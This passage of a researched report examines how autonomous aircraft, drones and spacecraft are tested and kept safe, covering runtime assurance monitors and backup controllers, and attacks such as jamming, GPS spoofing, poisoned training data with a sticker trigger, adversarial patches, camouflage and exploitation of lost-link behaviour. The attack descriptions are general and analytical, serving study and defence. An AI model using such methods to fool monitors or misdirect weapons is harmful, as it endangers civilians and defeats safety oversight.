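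More complicated trials followed quickly. In October the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November Stassis reported the first formation flight of several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which used tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). On 1 December she reported that the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Four of the aircraft are now in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

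Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that operational crews from an Air Force unit were flying the YFQ-44A six months after its first flight, and quotes a speaker who was pleased that the unit needed only "minimal testing". Early use by ordinary crews can reveal awkward procedures that test pilots would work around, but it does not replace testing what the aircraft does when its link fails.

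The US Navy has tested autonomous aircraft at greater distances. In January, its aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), described an event in which two BQM-177A jets defended patrol areas against simulated aircraft. NAVAIR called it its first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range. An operator who cannot see the aircraft may still be able to intervene if the communications link is working.

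### What trials can show about acting alone

A pilot in the cockpit lets engineers test situations that they would not risk with an uncrewed aircraft. On the X-62A, they could change an agent one day and fly it towards another fighter the next morning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a separate series of flights in which a pilot tried to push the aircraft past its safety limits while a protective program corrected the commands.

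But safety pilots also affect the evidence from a flight trial. When a pilot takes over, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered. When neither pilot takes over, the flight shows that the agent did not alarm two experienced people, which is useful but depends on their judgment. The pilots also handle problems that may be outside the agent's task, such as an engine fault or a stray aircraft. An uncrewed version needs something else to handle those problems, and a flight with pilots aboard does not test that replacement.

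No one aboard a satellite can take over by hand, and the satellite is sometimes out of contact with the ground. InnoCube's first test was controlled live from the ground, but its later 15-minute runs followed stored commands without supervision, so only the onboard safety program could have stopped the network if it had misbehaved. Those runs are therefore better evidence about unattended operation than any of the dogfights, even though the task was much easier.

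InnoCube could take that risk because it can safely do nothing. If the satellite exceeds a limit, the safety program switches off the learned controller, as the ECSS machine-learning handbook advises, and the satellite drifts. Solar panels on each long side collect enough power even while it tumbles. An Astrobee can likewise stop and hover, but a fighter a second away from another aircraft and a lander descending to Mars have no such option.

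Engineers could get closer to those conditions by keeping the pilot aboard but letting an automatic monitor intervene first. The pilot would act only if the monitor did not. Whenever the pilot had to act, the team would have found a case in which the aircraft could not yet fly alone.

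## Monitors and backup controllers that act during operation

Runtime assurance places a checked program between an unproven controller and the vehicle it steers. The program monitors the vehicle during operation and overrides the controller when a command would take the vehicle past a safety limit. Safety pilots did much the same job on the X-62A, and an automatic monitor can do it on a drone in a jammed area or a spacecraft near Mars.

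Hobbs and colleagues, who support this method, claim in their 2022 tutorial that a properly assured system keeps the vehicle safe whatever main controller it has, and that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when they change that controller. If so, an army could retrain a drone's steering network weekly without having to prove anything new about the network.

A runtime assurance system has four parts. The main controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, runs the vehicle nearly all the time. A monitor repeatedly compares the vehicle's condition with the safety limits. A backup controller, usually much simpler, can bring the vehicle to safety but cannot carry out the mission. A switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

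The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, relies on this to let outside users upload their own programs to drive its small robots. The staff do not have to verify the code, because a safety program alters any command that would make two robots collide.

### Why obeying the limits now is not enough

Engineers describe a vehicle by its state, which includes its position, speed, fuel and anything else that affects what it can do next. The constraint set contains every state that is currently within the safety limits. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the vehicle can be kept within those limits forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

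The safe set depends on both the backup controller and the vehicle. A car with worn brakes has a smaller safe set than the same car with new ones. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve.

Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a station. It is d metres away, closing at v metres a second, and can brake at a metres per second squared. If t seconds pass before braking starts, the craft travels vt metres in that time and another v²/(2a) metres while it slows down. It can avoid a collision only if

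vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With the station 100 metres away and braking of 0.05 metres per second squared, the speed limit depends heavily on the delay:

| Delay before braking | Example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ideal onboard monitor | 3.2 m/s |
| 10 seconds | An alert crew member | 2.7 m/s |
| 20 minutes | A controller on Earth, with the craft near Mars | 0.08 m/s |

At 0.08 metres a second, the craft takes about 20 minutes to cover the 100 metres, so it would cover almost all the available distance during the delay. A faster radio or a better-trained controller would not help, so the override has to be on board.

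The formula also assumes that the craft keeps a steady speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might be using the thrusters to speed it up. If the craft accelerates at 0.05 metres per second squared throughout a 10-second delay, the limit falls from 2.7 to about 2.2 metres per second. A designer who wants protection from any fault in the main controller has to use the lower figure.

### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

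The oldest form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its classic form. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup beforehand, but not the main controller. The monitor switches control to the backup if the vehicle could leave the safe set before the next check.

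Suppose the spacecraft is 50 metres from the station and closing at 2.2 metres a second. It could stop in 48.4 metres, so it is still safe. The main controller orders full forward thrust, and the monitor checks once a second. After one second of that thrust, the craft would be 47.8 metres away and would need 50.6 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. The backup brakes at full power and stops the craft 1.6 metres from the station.

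Switching to the backup controller can be abrupt. The backup may also return control as soon as the danger passes and then take it back a moment later. This rapid switching wears out equipment. Designers can avoid it by making the backup keep control until another condition is met, such as a minimum time passing or the path ahead being clear.

Filtering makes smaller corrections. It uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the spacecraft, this function can be the stopping margin d − v²/(2a). The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin approaches zero. The filter then picks the command closest to the main controller's from those that satisfy the limit.

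Suppose the margin may shrink by no more than 5 percent of its current size each second. At 2 metres a second, full forward thrust shrinks it by 4 metres a second, coasting shrinks it by 2, and full braking leaves it unchanged. If the main controller keeps asking for full forward thrust at that speed, the two methods respond as follows:

| Distance to station | Stopping margin | Switch | Filter |
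|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Full forward thrust | Half forward thrust |
| 60 m | 20 m | Full forward thrust | Half braking |
| 45 m | 5 m | Full forward thrust | 88 percent braking |
| 42 m | 2 m | Full braking | 95 percent braking |

The filter intervenes much earlier but never jumps from full thrust to full braking. Designers can raise the 5 percent figure to give the main controller more freedom, but this makes the eventual correction sharper. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a similar problem, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches.

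Filters need more computing power than switches because they solve a small optimisation problem at every step. They also need a backup for when no permitted command exists, for instance after an unexpected push has moved the vehicle outside the safe set. Many spacecraft thrusters can only be fully on or off, which suits a switch better.

### Finding the safe set in advance or in flight

The braking formula describes the safe set explicitly. Engineers derive the formula before the mission, and the monitor only has to insert the current distance and speed. This works for a craft moving in a straight line. With more variables, engineers often cannot find the exact boundary of the safe set and settle for a much smaller region that they can prove safe. The monitor then overrides the main controller in many situations that were not dangerous.

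At every check, a predictive monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over and tests whether the path stays within the limits, so it does not need the boundary. The simulated path also has to end somewhere the vehicle can remain. Otherwise, an aircraft could pass the check with a path that is clear for ten seconds but ends with the aircraft heading towards a mountain.

A backup controller can park a car or fly an aircraft in circles, but the options for a spacecraft near a station are less obvious. If the spacecraft stops directly ahead of or behind the station on the same orbit, it will stay there, at least in the usual simplified model, but if it stops above or below the station, it will drift. It can also enter an elliptical path around the station that needs no thrust.

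Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they run. Engineers can compensate by simulating a range of winds, sensor errors and engine performance, and requiring every resulting path to be safe. This takes more computing and makes the monitor more cautious.

Several monitors on the same vehicle may also have to act together. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover that must never run out of power. Its planning monitor sends it back to the last charging station before its remaining energy falls below what it has used since leaving. That is enough energy only if the rover takes an energy-efficient route, which its unproven navigation controller does not guarantee. When the planning component switches to its backup, the navigation component must therefore switch too, or the rover could be stranded even though each monitor works correctly on its own.

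### Backups that nobody has proved

The classic Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and for complicated vehicles they may not be able to produce one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan during operation:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
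2. An unproven planner adds a series of commands to follow it, ending in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely.
3. The monitor simulates the complete plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the vehicle carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed.

The vehicle therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones. But a monitor that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions, and the vehicle might never do anything useful. So they also prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the main controller's commands always go through.

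They also simulated groups of F-16s crossing a circle under the control of imperfect neural networks. Aircraft collided when the networks flew them alone, but with the new architecture 15 aircraft crossed in a pattern resembling a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the aircraft, and in a simulation that model can be exact.

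### A system that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on fighter jets for years, as a backup to the pilot, who is the main controller. It uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map, and repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a single recovery manoeuvre. In the F-16, this manoeuvre rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, then returns it to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

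This system saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016. A recorded voice had already called "altitude, altitude" at about 11,000 feet and then told him to pull up, but he was unconscious and could not respond.

By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Each case involves some judgment, because the pilot might have recovered in time without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious and diving at the ground.

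The designers' priorities for the system were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent crashes. It therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for a recovery manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

The designers of Auto GCAS had good reason to worry about interference, as one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted by the time only 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery, so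 Auto GCAS waits until then to intervene.

These choices suit an aircraft whose pilot is nearly always right, but some would be wrong for a drone flown by an unproven neural network. If equipment that Auto GCAS depends on fails, the system does not activate, because a false position might cause it to fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot must then avoid the ground without its help, as pilots did before 2014. A drone would have only the unproven network, so its designers would need spare sensors or a fallback that works without the missing data.

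False alarms also have a different effect when a network is in control, because it will not switch the monitor off as a human operator who had lost trust in it might. But a drone that breaks off its mission several times a day is of little use, so its owners may loosen the monitor's limits.

### When the monitor has to recognise obstacles

Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, but a vehicle on a road or an unfamiliar landing site has to detect obstacles as it goes. If the monitor relies on the same neural network as the main controller, both will miss any obstacle the network fails to detect.

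The Perception Simplex architecture gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a conventional geometric method instead of a trained network. Engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, it would always detect a half-metre obstacle 30 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared could then travel at up to about 17 metres per second and still stop in time, or somewhat less allowing for reaction time.

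This monitor brakes unnecessarily for obstacles that are not in the car's way, because it has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the neural network's estimate of the lanes. Designers normally keep such unproven information away from a safety monitor, but Bansal and colleagues prove that using it does no harm if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not feed into each other and only the obstacle detector fails.

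In simulation tests, the main controller was made to ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a monitor and in no runs with a monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs with the older monitor and in seven with the new one. In a separate test, the monitor passed the obstacle's position back to the planning software so that the car could steer round it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

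The proof assumes that sensors work and obstacles stand still, although it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. It only requires that neither detector depend on the other's output, so both can depend on the same sensors. In the test, one neural network detected both the lanes and the obstacles. Glare from a low sun could make such a network miss an obstacle and misplace the lane markings at the same time, and the guarantee does not cover a double failure. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is somewhat riskier than the older one in that case, but they accept this in return for fewer needless stops.

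### A route to approval

ASTM International, which publishes voluntary industry standards, issued F3269 in 2017 as the first standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft. The standard follows the Simplex architecture. A 2021 revision also allowed filters.

F3269 moves most of the burden of proof from the complex function to the parts that keep it within safe limits. For a spacecraft with a learned approach controller, the developers could leave that controller largely unproved, but they would have to show that the monitor calculates the stopping distance correctly, that the switch works, and that the backup can always brake in time. The monitor, switch and backup can all be ordinary code that engineers trace to written requirements.

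They can also verify the parts separately. Suppose one team proves that the position sensor is never wrong by more than 2 metres, and another proves that the monitor prevents collisions if the error is at most 2 metres. Together, these proofs show that the monitor prevents collisions when it uses that sensor. If someone later fits a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 3 metres, the second proof no longer applies, and the records show why.

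An aircraft may need several recovery functions, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and these can conflict. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might climb to avoid a hill and enter forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this integration greatly increases cost and development time.

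Meeting F3269 is not approval in itself, because a regulator must still accept the standard as a way of showing that a particular aircraft is safe. Military programmes get less formal credit for a monitor, because adding one does not lower the rigour that MIL-STD-882E requires when the worst possible accident is catastrophic.

### Does a monitor make the main controller's flaws harmless?

Even a good monitor sometimes fails, so the main controller's quality still matters. Suppose the main controller puts an aircraft in danger once every 1,000 flight hours. To limit crashes to one per billion hours, the monitor and backup could fail in only one of every million dangerous situations. Showing this through tests would take about 3 million successful interventions, by the 3/n rule. If the main controller caused danger only once every million hours, about 3,000 would be enough. Hobbs and colleagues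 say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the vehicle's state. Suppose the spacecraft's sensor gives the distance to the station as 100 metres when it is really 80. At 3.1 metres a second, the craft needs 96 metres to stop, so the monitor does not intervene. Even if the craft starts braking at once, it will hit the station at nearly 1.3 metres a second. If designers know that the error cannot exceed 20 metres, they can lower the speed limit for a 100-metre reading to 2.8 metres a second. But nobody can state a maximum error with certainty when a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, and landers have crashed after their software relied on false readings.

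A monitor can enforce only limits that someone has written down in terms it can measure. Limits on distance, speed or the edge of a permitted area are easy to write this way. A monitor could therefore enforce the limits on time and area that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous weapon, for example by stopping a drone from searching beyond 3 kilometres. But a position limit cannot determine whether a target is lawful. That may depend on whether a vehicle is an ambulance, whether a soldier is surrendering, or how many civilians are in the next building.

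A monitor could use the list of recognised objects that Zheng and colleagues propose, and block any attack on an object listed as civilian. They also want the software to report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so the monitor could block attacks on unknown objects too. The monitor would still permit an attack on an ambulance that the network had labelled as a tank with high confidence.

Finally, the vehicle needs a safe action to fall back on. In cruise, a spacecraft can go into safe mode and wait for instructions. On 4 July 2015, ten days before reaching Pluto, NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode after its main computer became overloaded. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the probe had time to wait. Controllers returned it to normal operation by 7 July.

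A lander in the middle of its final burn cannot safely shut off its engine. If it is 1,000 metres above Mars and falling at 80 metres a second, it will hit the ground about 10 seconds after the engine stops. The only safe fallback may be another controller that can complete the landing, although a crewed lander with a separate ascent engine can sometimes return to orbit. Engineers then have to prove that the backup controller is safe, instead of the primary one. Automatic flight termination works on rockets partly because destroying the rocket is an acceptable fallback.

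Many fallbacks are also temporary and depend on a person stepping in. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles to give people time to intervene. Fuel limits how long the aircraft can circle, and jamming may prevent anyone from intervening.

### The advocates' reply

Defenders of runtime assurance reply that systems without monitors depend on the same conditions. An autopilot without a monitor also needs accurate sensors, and a lander without a safe fallback is in the same danger whichever software controls it. Mehmood and colleagues similarly point out that traditional proofs carried out before flight also assume an accurate model of the vehicle. Adding a monitor does not solve these problems, but it does prevent others, such as a neural network suddenly accelerating a spacecraft towards a station.

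A monitor with a backup controller works well where engineers can specify the limit and the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. However, the monitor adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one when a simple controller could do the whole job. The satellite experiment published in October 2026 may add evidence from orbit once the team releases the rest of its results.

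Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that guidance on nuclear power, aviation and space now converges on the same pattern, in which learned software proposes actions and an independent check can refuse them. They work for MSBAI, which builds such a system, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They acknowledge that their sources range from proposed rules to research papers and do not form a single certification scheme.

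Grosvenor and colleagues are right that a network cannot serve as its own monitor, because it can assign high confidence to a wrong output in conditions it has never encountered. But they also require safety-critical AI to have a human who can override it. A drone in a jammed area or a lander during descent cannot meet that requirement while it is out of contact, so its fallback has to work without a person until contact returns or the task ends.

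## Tests against jamming, deception and attack

An enemy can deliberately cut the link between a machine and its operator, which makes the calculations engineers use for accidents unreliable. If a drone loses its radio link on one flight in 100, and its target recogniser makes a serious mistake on one flight in 1,000, both should happen by chance on about one flight in 100,000. An enemy who jams the link over a field full of decoys can cause both on the same flight. The jamming also cuts off the operator, who might have noticed the decoys.

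### The main routes of attack

| Route | What the enemy does | Why ordinary tests can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the operator's signal or satellite navigation | Most test flights have a working link |
| False navigation signals | Imitates a navigation satellite, so that the machine miscalculates its position | The receiver shows no fault |
| Deceptive appearance | Uses decoys, camouflage or printed patterns to mislead a recogniser | The test pictures contain none of them |
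| Corrupted training data | Plants misleading examples before the network is trained | The network does well on normal pictures |
| Intrusion | Alters or overloads the onboard software | Testers run a clean copy |

In June 2012 a University of Texas group led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. The autopilot calculated that the drone was rising and made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. Ukraine now has drones that navigate by comparing roads and rivers on camera with stored satellite pictures, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). False satellite signals do not affect that method, but it needs a clear view of the ground.

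Corrupted training data are harder to notice. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a network that read ordinary road signs correctly but misread most stop signs as speed limit signs if they carried a small sticker. An accuracy test would not reveal this unless the test images included signs with the sticker. CSIS found that some Ukrainian developers train their models on pictures from social media, where an enemy could post doctored ones.

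### Hiding a tank or a boat

DARPA started a programme called GARD in 2019 because existing defences protected networks only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). One of its main products was Armory, a testbed where researchers run a defence against many known attacks in varied scenarios (DARPA, 2021). In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), a DARPA official gives the example of a sticker that makes a network label a tank as a school bus. By then DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and was winding the programme down. Armory makes it harder for developers to claim success after stopping one easy attack, but it can't test defences against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

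Ordinary camouflage can confuse a recogniser. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained one on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types and tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. They used a single score from 0 to 100 for how correctly it named the vehicles and how accurately it marked their positions. They also added training pictures in which an image generator had painted camouflage onto the vehicles.

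| Test pictures | Trained on plain vehicles | With generated camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The retraining recovered a little under half of the loss. It didn't help with multispectral covers, which also hide a vehicle from infrared sensors, probably because the generator had seen few of them. The drop in that row is small enough to be chance. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle, so the hard part was telling similar types apart. The types included the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, and confusing those two could mean attacking one's own side. The test did not measure performance from a drone a kilometre away, which would be a harder task.

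Researchers have put more effort into adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to mislead a neural network. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested patches on pictures of uncrewed attack boats approaching a port. The patches hid the boat from the camera software in up to 29 percent of attempts, but in 420 configurations, none made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. Hiding from the camera achieves little if the port has radar, because a radar track with no matching boat on camera raises an alarm.

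Disguise is a bigger threat, because a fishing boat carrying dummies, like those Houthi forces have used in Red Sea attacks, can pass both the camera and the radar check. Reifschneider therefore compared what a boat looks like with how it moves. In simulated attacks, boats disguised as pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. A check on how fast they were closing in caught 94 to 95 percent of them, while a check on speed alone caught 12 percent. Used together, the checks also flagged 12.3 percent of real pleasure craft, so a port with 100 of them a day would get about a dozen false alarms daily. An attacker can stay below both limits, but then needs about half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles. A late turn towards the port can still cut the warning to about a minute.

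*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) came to a similar view of patches seen from the air. It reports that they worked badly or not at all, and points out that putting a bag over a stop sign also defeats a stop-sign detector. Later results are less reassuring. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) treats printed patches on car roofs as a practical way to hide from aerial cameras, and its new defence reduces the problem without removing it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports camouflage that hid every vehicle in a physical test, although the test used photographs of projected images, not painted vehicles outdoors.

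### SABER and the missing field tests

Researchers ran nearly all these experiments under controlled conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to military AI in the field remain largely unknown. The SABER programme, the successor effort that DARPA launched in 2025, is meant to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack real systems outdoors.

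SABER's manager complained that testing had "been overly focused on the model", according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the computers used to train the network. SABER's red team may use any combination of physical tricks, jamming and hacking that makes the AI go wrong.

The plan in Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

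R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to comparable numbers, and the three weights θ add up to one. With equal weights and all three quantities at 0.5, R is 2. If the team halves the cost of its attack, R rises to 2.4, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. That 20 percent improvement is the programme's target for the third experiment.

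Including cost makes sense because an enemy will use a cheap attack more often. But the score measures how much the red team has improved, and a commander also needs to know how often the vehicle still gets through. The formula for the drone also contains an error. The slides define P as the drone's failure rate under attack divided by its normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score. DARPA presumably corrected the formula before using it.

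Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results are public yet.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence from the field, but without the controls of a laboratory test. Both sides have put guidance for the final approach on board their drones to get round jamming. Russia's Lancet-3 had image-based homing by late 2023, and Ukraine showed similar drones in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

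The best-known figures, from CSIS, are success rates of 10 to 20 percent without such guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives 20 percent without a module made by The Fourth Law and 80 percent with it, based on preliminary data from one brigade. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because The Fourth Law was among the companies that CSIS interviewed.

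The comparison depends heavily on the pilot. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent without help. If such pilots received the first guided drones, the true gain might be from 40 to 75 percent, not quite double, whereas a novice who went from 15 to 75 percent would have improved fivefold. The early sample was also small, because guided drones made up about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's purchases in 2024, according to Breaking Defense.

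The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a unit launches 100 drones, 30 crash or lose their way before locking on, and 56 of the remaining 70 hit, the success rate is 80 percent per lock but 56 percent per launch. A commander planning an attack needs the per-launch figure, but a manufacturer has reason to quote the higher one.

Some users were much less impressed. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was "still raw" and bad at following vehicles over rough ground. A developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. DW describes soldiers' reports that the German HX-2 drone often crashed and seldom hit its target. Its maker, Helsing, denies this.

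The technology has since spread. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. An army short of money keeps buying it, which is fairly good evidence that onboard guidance helps but poor evidence for any particular percentage. None of these figures covers what the drones hit when they missed their targets. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris, though it could as easily have hit a house.

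Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming without recognition software. Each drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. Because a person stays in control, these drones are much easier to approve than ones that rely on recognition software. However, the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

### What is known about the V2U

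Tan writes that Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets by itself after launch. Ukrainian intelligence labelled the drone "autonomous".

The Institute for the Study of War describes what is probably the same drone, without naming it. It carries a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres, navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, and processes video on a commercial Nvidia Jetson computer. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in May 2025, in groups of two to six. The drones had wings in different colours, apparently so they could recognise each other.

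Wreckage can confirm the computer, the camera and the paint, but it is much weaker evidence of how the software chose targets. Nobody has published a hit rate or a count of wrong targets. Both accounts rest largely on Ukrainian sources, who know the drone best but are also at war with its makers. If the colours do guide the drones' behaviour, copying them would be an obvious step for Ukraine.

### What to do when the link goes dead

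Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. There are four basic choices, and an enemy can exploit each of them:

| Response | Reason to choose it | How an enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the drone | Follow it to its crew, or use false signals to bring it down elsewhere |
| Hold | Gives the link time to recover | Keep jamming until the battery runs out |
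| Abort | Limits harm to bystanders | Stop every attack with a cheap jammer |
| Continue | Makes jamming pointless | Lure it to a decoy while nobody can call it off |

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 spy drone, almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told reporters that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then faked its GPS position, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence is inconclusive.

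It is usually a bad idea for a drone to respond to a lost link in the same way throughout its flight. An attack drone could return if it loses the link on the way out, abort if it is searching and has no confirmed target, and continue only if a person has already confirmed one. Even then, an ambulance may drive up to the target after the link is lost, when the operator can no longer call off the attack. Designers have to accept that risk or make the drone abort whenever it loses the link, which would let an enemy protect the target by jamming.

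Engineers like a drone to have a fixed response to a lost link because they can test it, but an enemy can also learn it. Varying the route home is a reasonable compromise, since it makes an ambush harder without changing what the drone may attack. Testers should cut the link in every phase of the flight, including just after an operator has sent a cancellation, then restore it and send false commands to see whether the drone obeys them.

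Satellites have a milder form of the same problem. Safe mode protects a satellite from most faults, but an attacker who could trigger it repeatedly would keep the satellite out of service without damaging anything.

### Hacking satellites on purpose

The US Air Force began a public contest called Hack-A-Sat in 2020 to find out what outsiders could do to space systems. The early finals used satellite hardware on the ground. In August 2023 five teams attacked Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit built for the purpose. One task was to photograph a place that the satellite's software was supposed to block. An Italian team, mHACKeroni, won the $50,000 first prize.

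Moonlighter had a separate computer for the contest, so that a mistake could not make the organisers lose the satellite. The contest gave both sides good practice, including in working with short radio passes. But organisers of such contests prepare weaknesses for the teams to find, so the results cannot be used to estimate how easily someone could break into a working military satellite.

A demonstration in Europe the same year addressed that question more directly. The European Space Agency (ESA) let a team from the defence company Thales attack OPS-SAT, an experimental satellite already in orbit. The team started with an ordinary user's access, installed its own code and altered the pictures the satellite sent to Earth. ESA kept control of the satellite throughout. The same intrusion could also have changed the decisions of a satellite that uses its own pictures to choose its next imaging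 target.

### Why safety and security teams work apart

Safety engineers and security specialists usually come from different professions and follow different standards. In civil aviation, for example, ARP4761A covers safety assessment and DO-326A covers security. Safety engineers estimate how often a part will fail, but nobody has a comparable rate for how often an enemy will try to interfere with the system. Secrecy also limits what the teams can share, because a list of a weapon's weaknesses is useful to the enemy.

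Safety and security teams can give conflicting advice, such as when the security team wants to install a fix today and the safety team wants to spend a month retesting the changed software. If each team signs off separately, neither may notice that the backup controller in the safety analysis receives its data through the link the security team is worried about.

The best-known joint method is STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed from an earlier technique for safety alone. For an attack drone, it would go roughly like this:

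1. The team lists the losses it will not accept, such as killing a civilian.
2. It identifies actions that could lead there, such as attacking after the operator has cancelled.
3. It asks how each could come about, whether through a bug, a hill in the way, jamming or a forged message.
4. It changes the design to deal with all those causes together.

Designers could make the drone attack only if it receives a final confirmation. A blocked cancellation would then be harmless, but a jammer could stop every attack. The method doesn't resolve that conflict, but it has people discuss it in one meeting before anyone has built the drone. Most of the evidence for the method consists of case studies, so it is unknown how many accidents or intrusions it prevents.

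Engineers can also combine the two concerns in the machine itself. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter with a backup controller of the Simplex type and a main controller confined to a restricted part of the computer. The researchers simulated an attack by code planted in that restricted part. When the code flooded the computer's memory, the quadcopter crashed. With a limit on memory use, it wobbled but recovered. When the code flooded the backup's side with messages, the quadcopter flew in widening circles until a monitor switched control to the backup, which steadied it.

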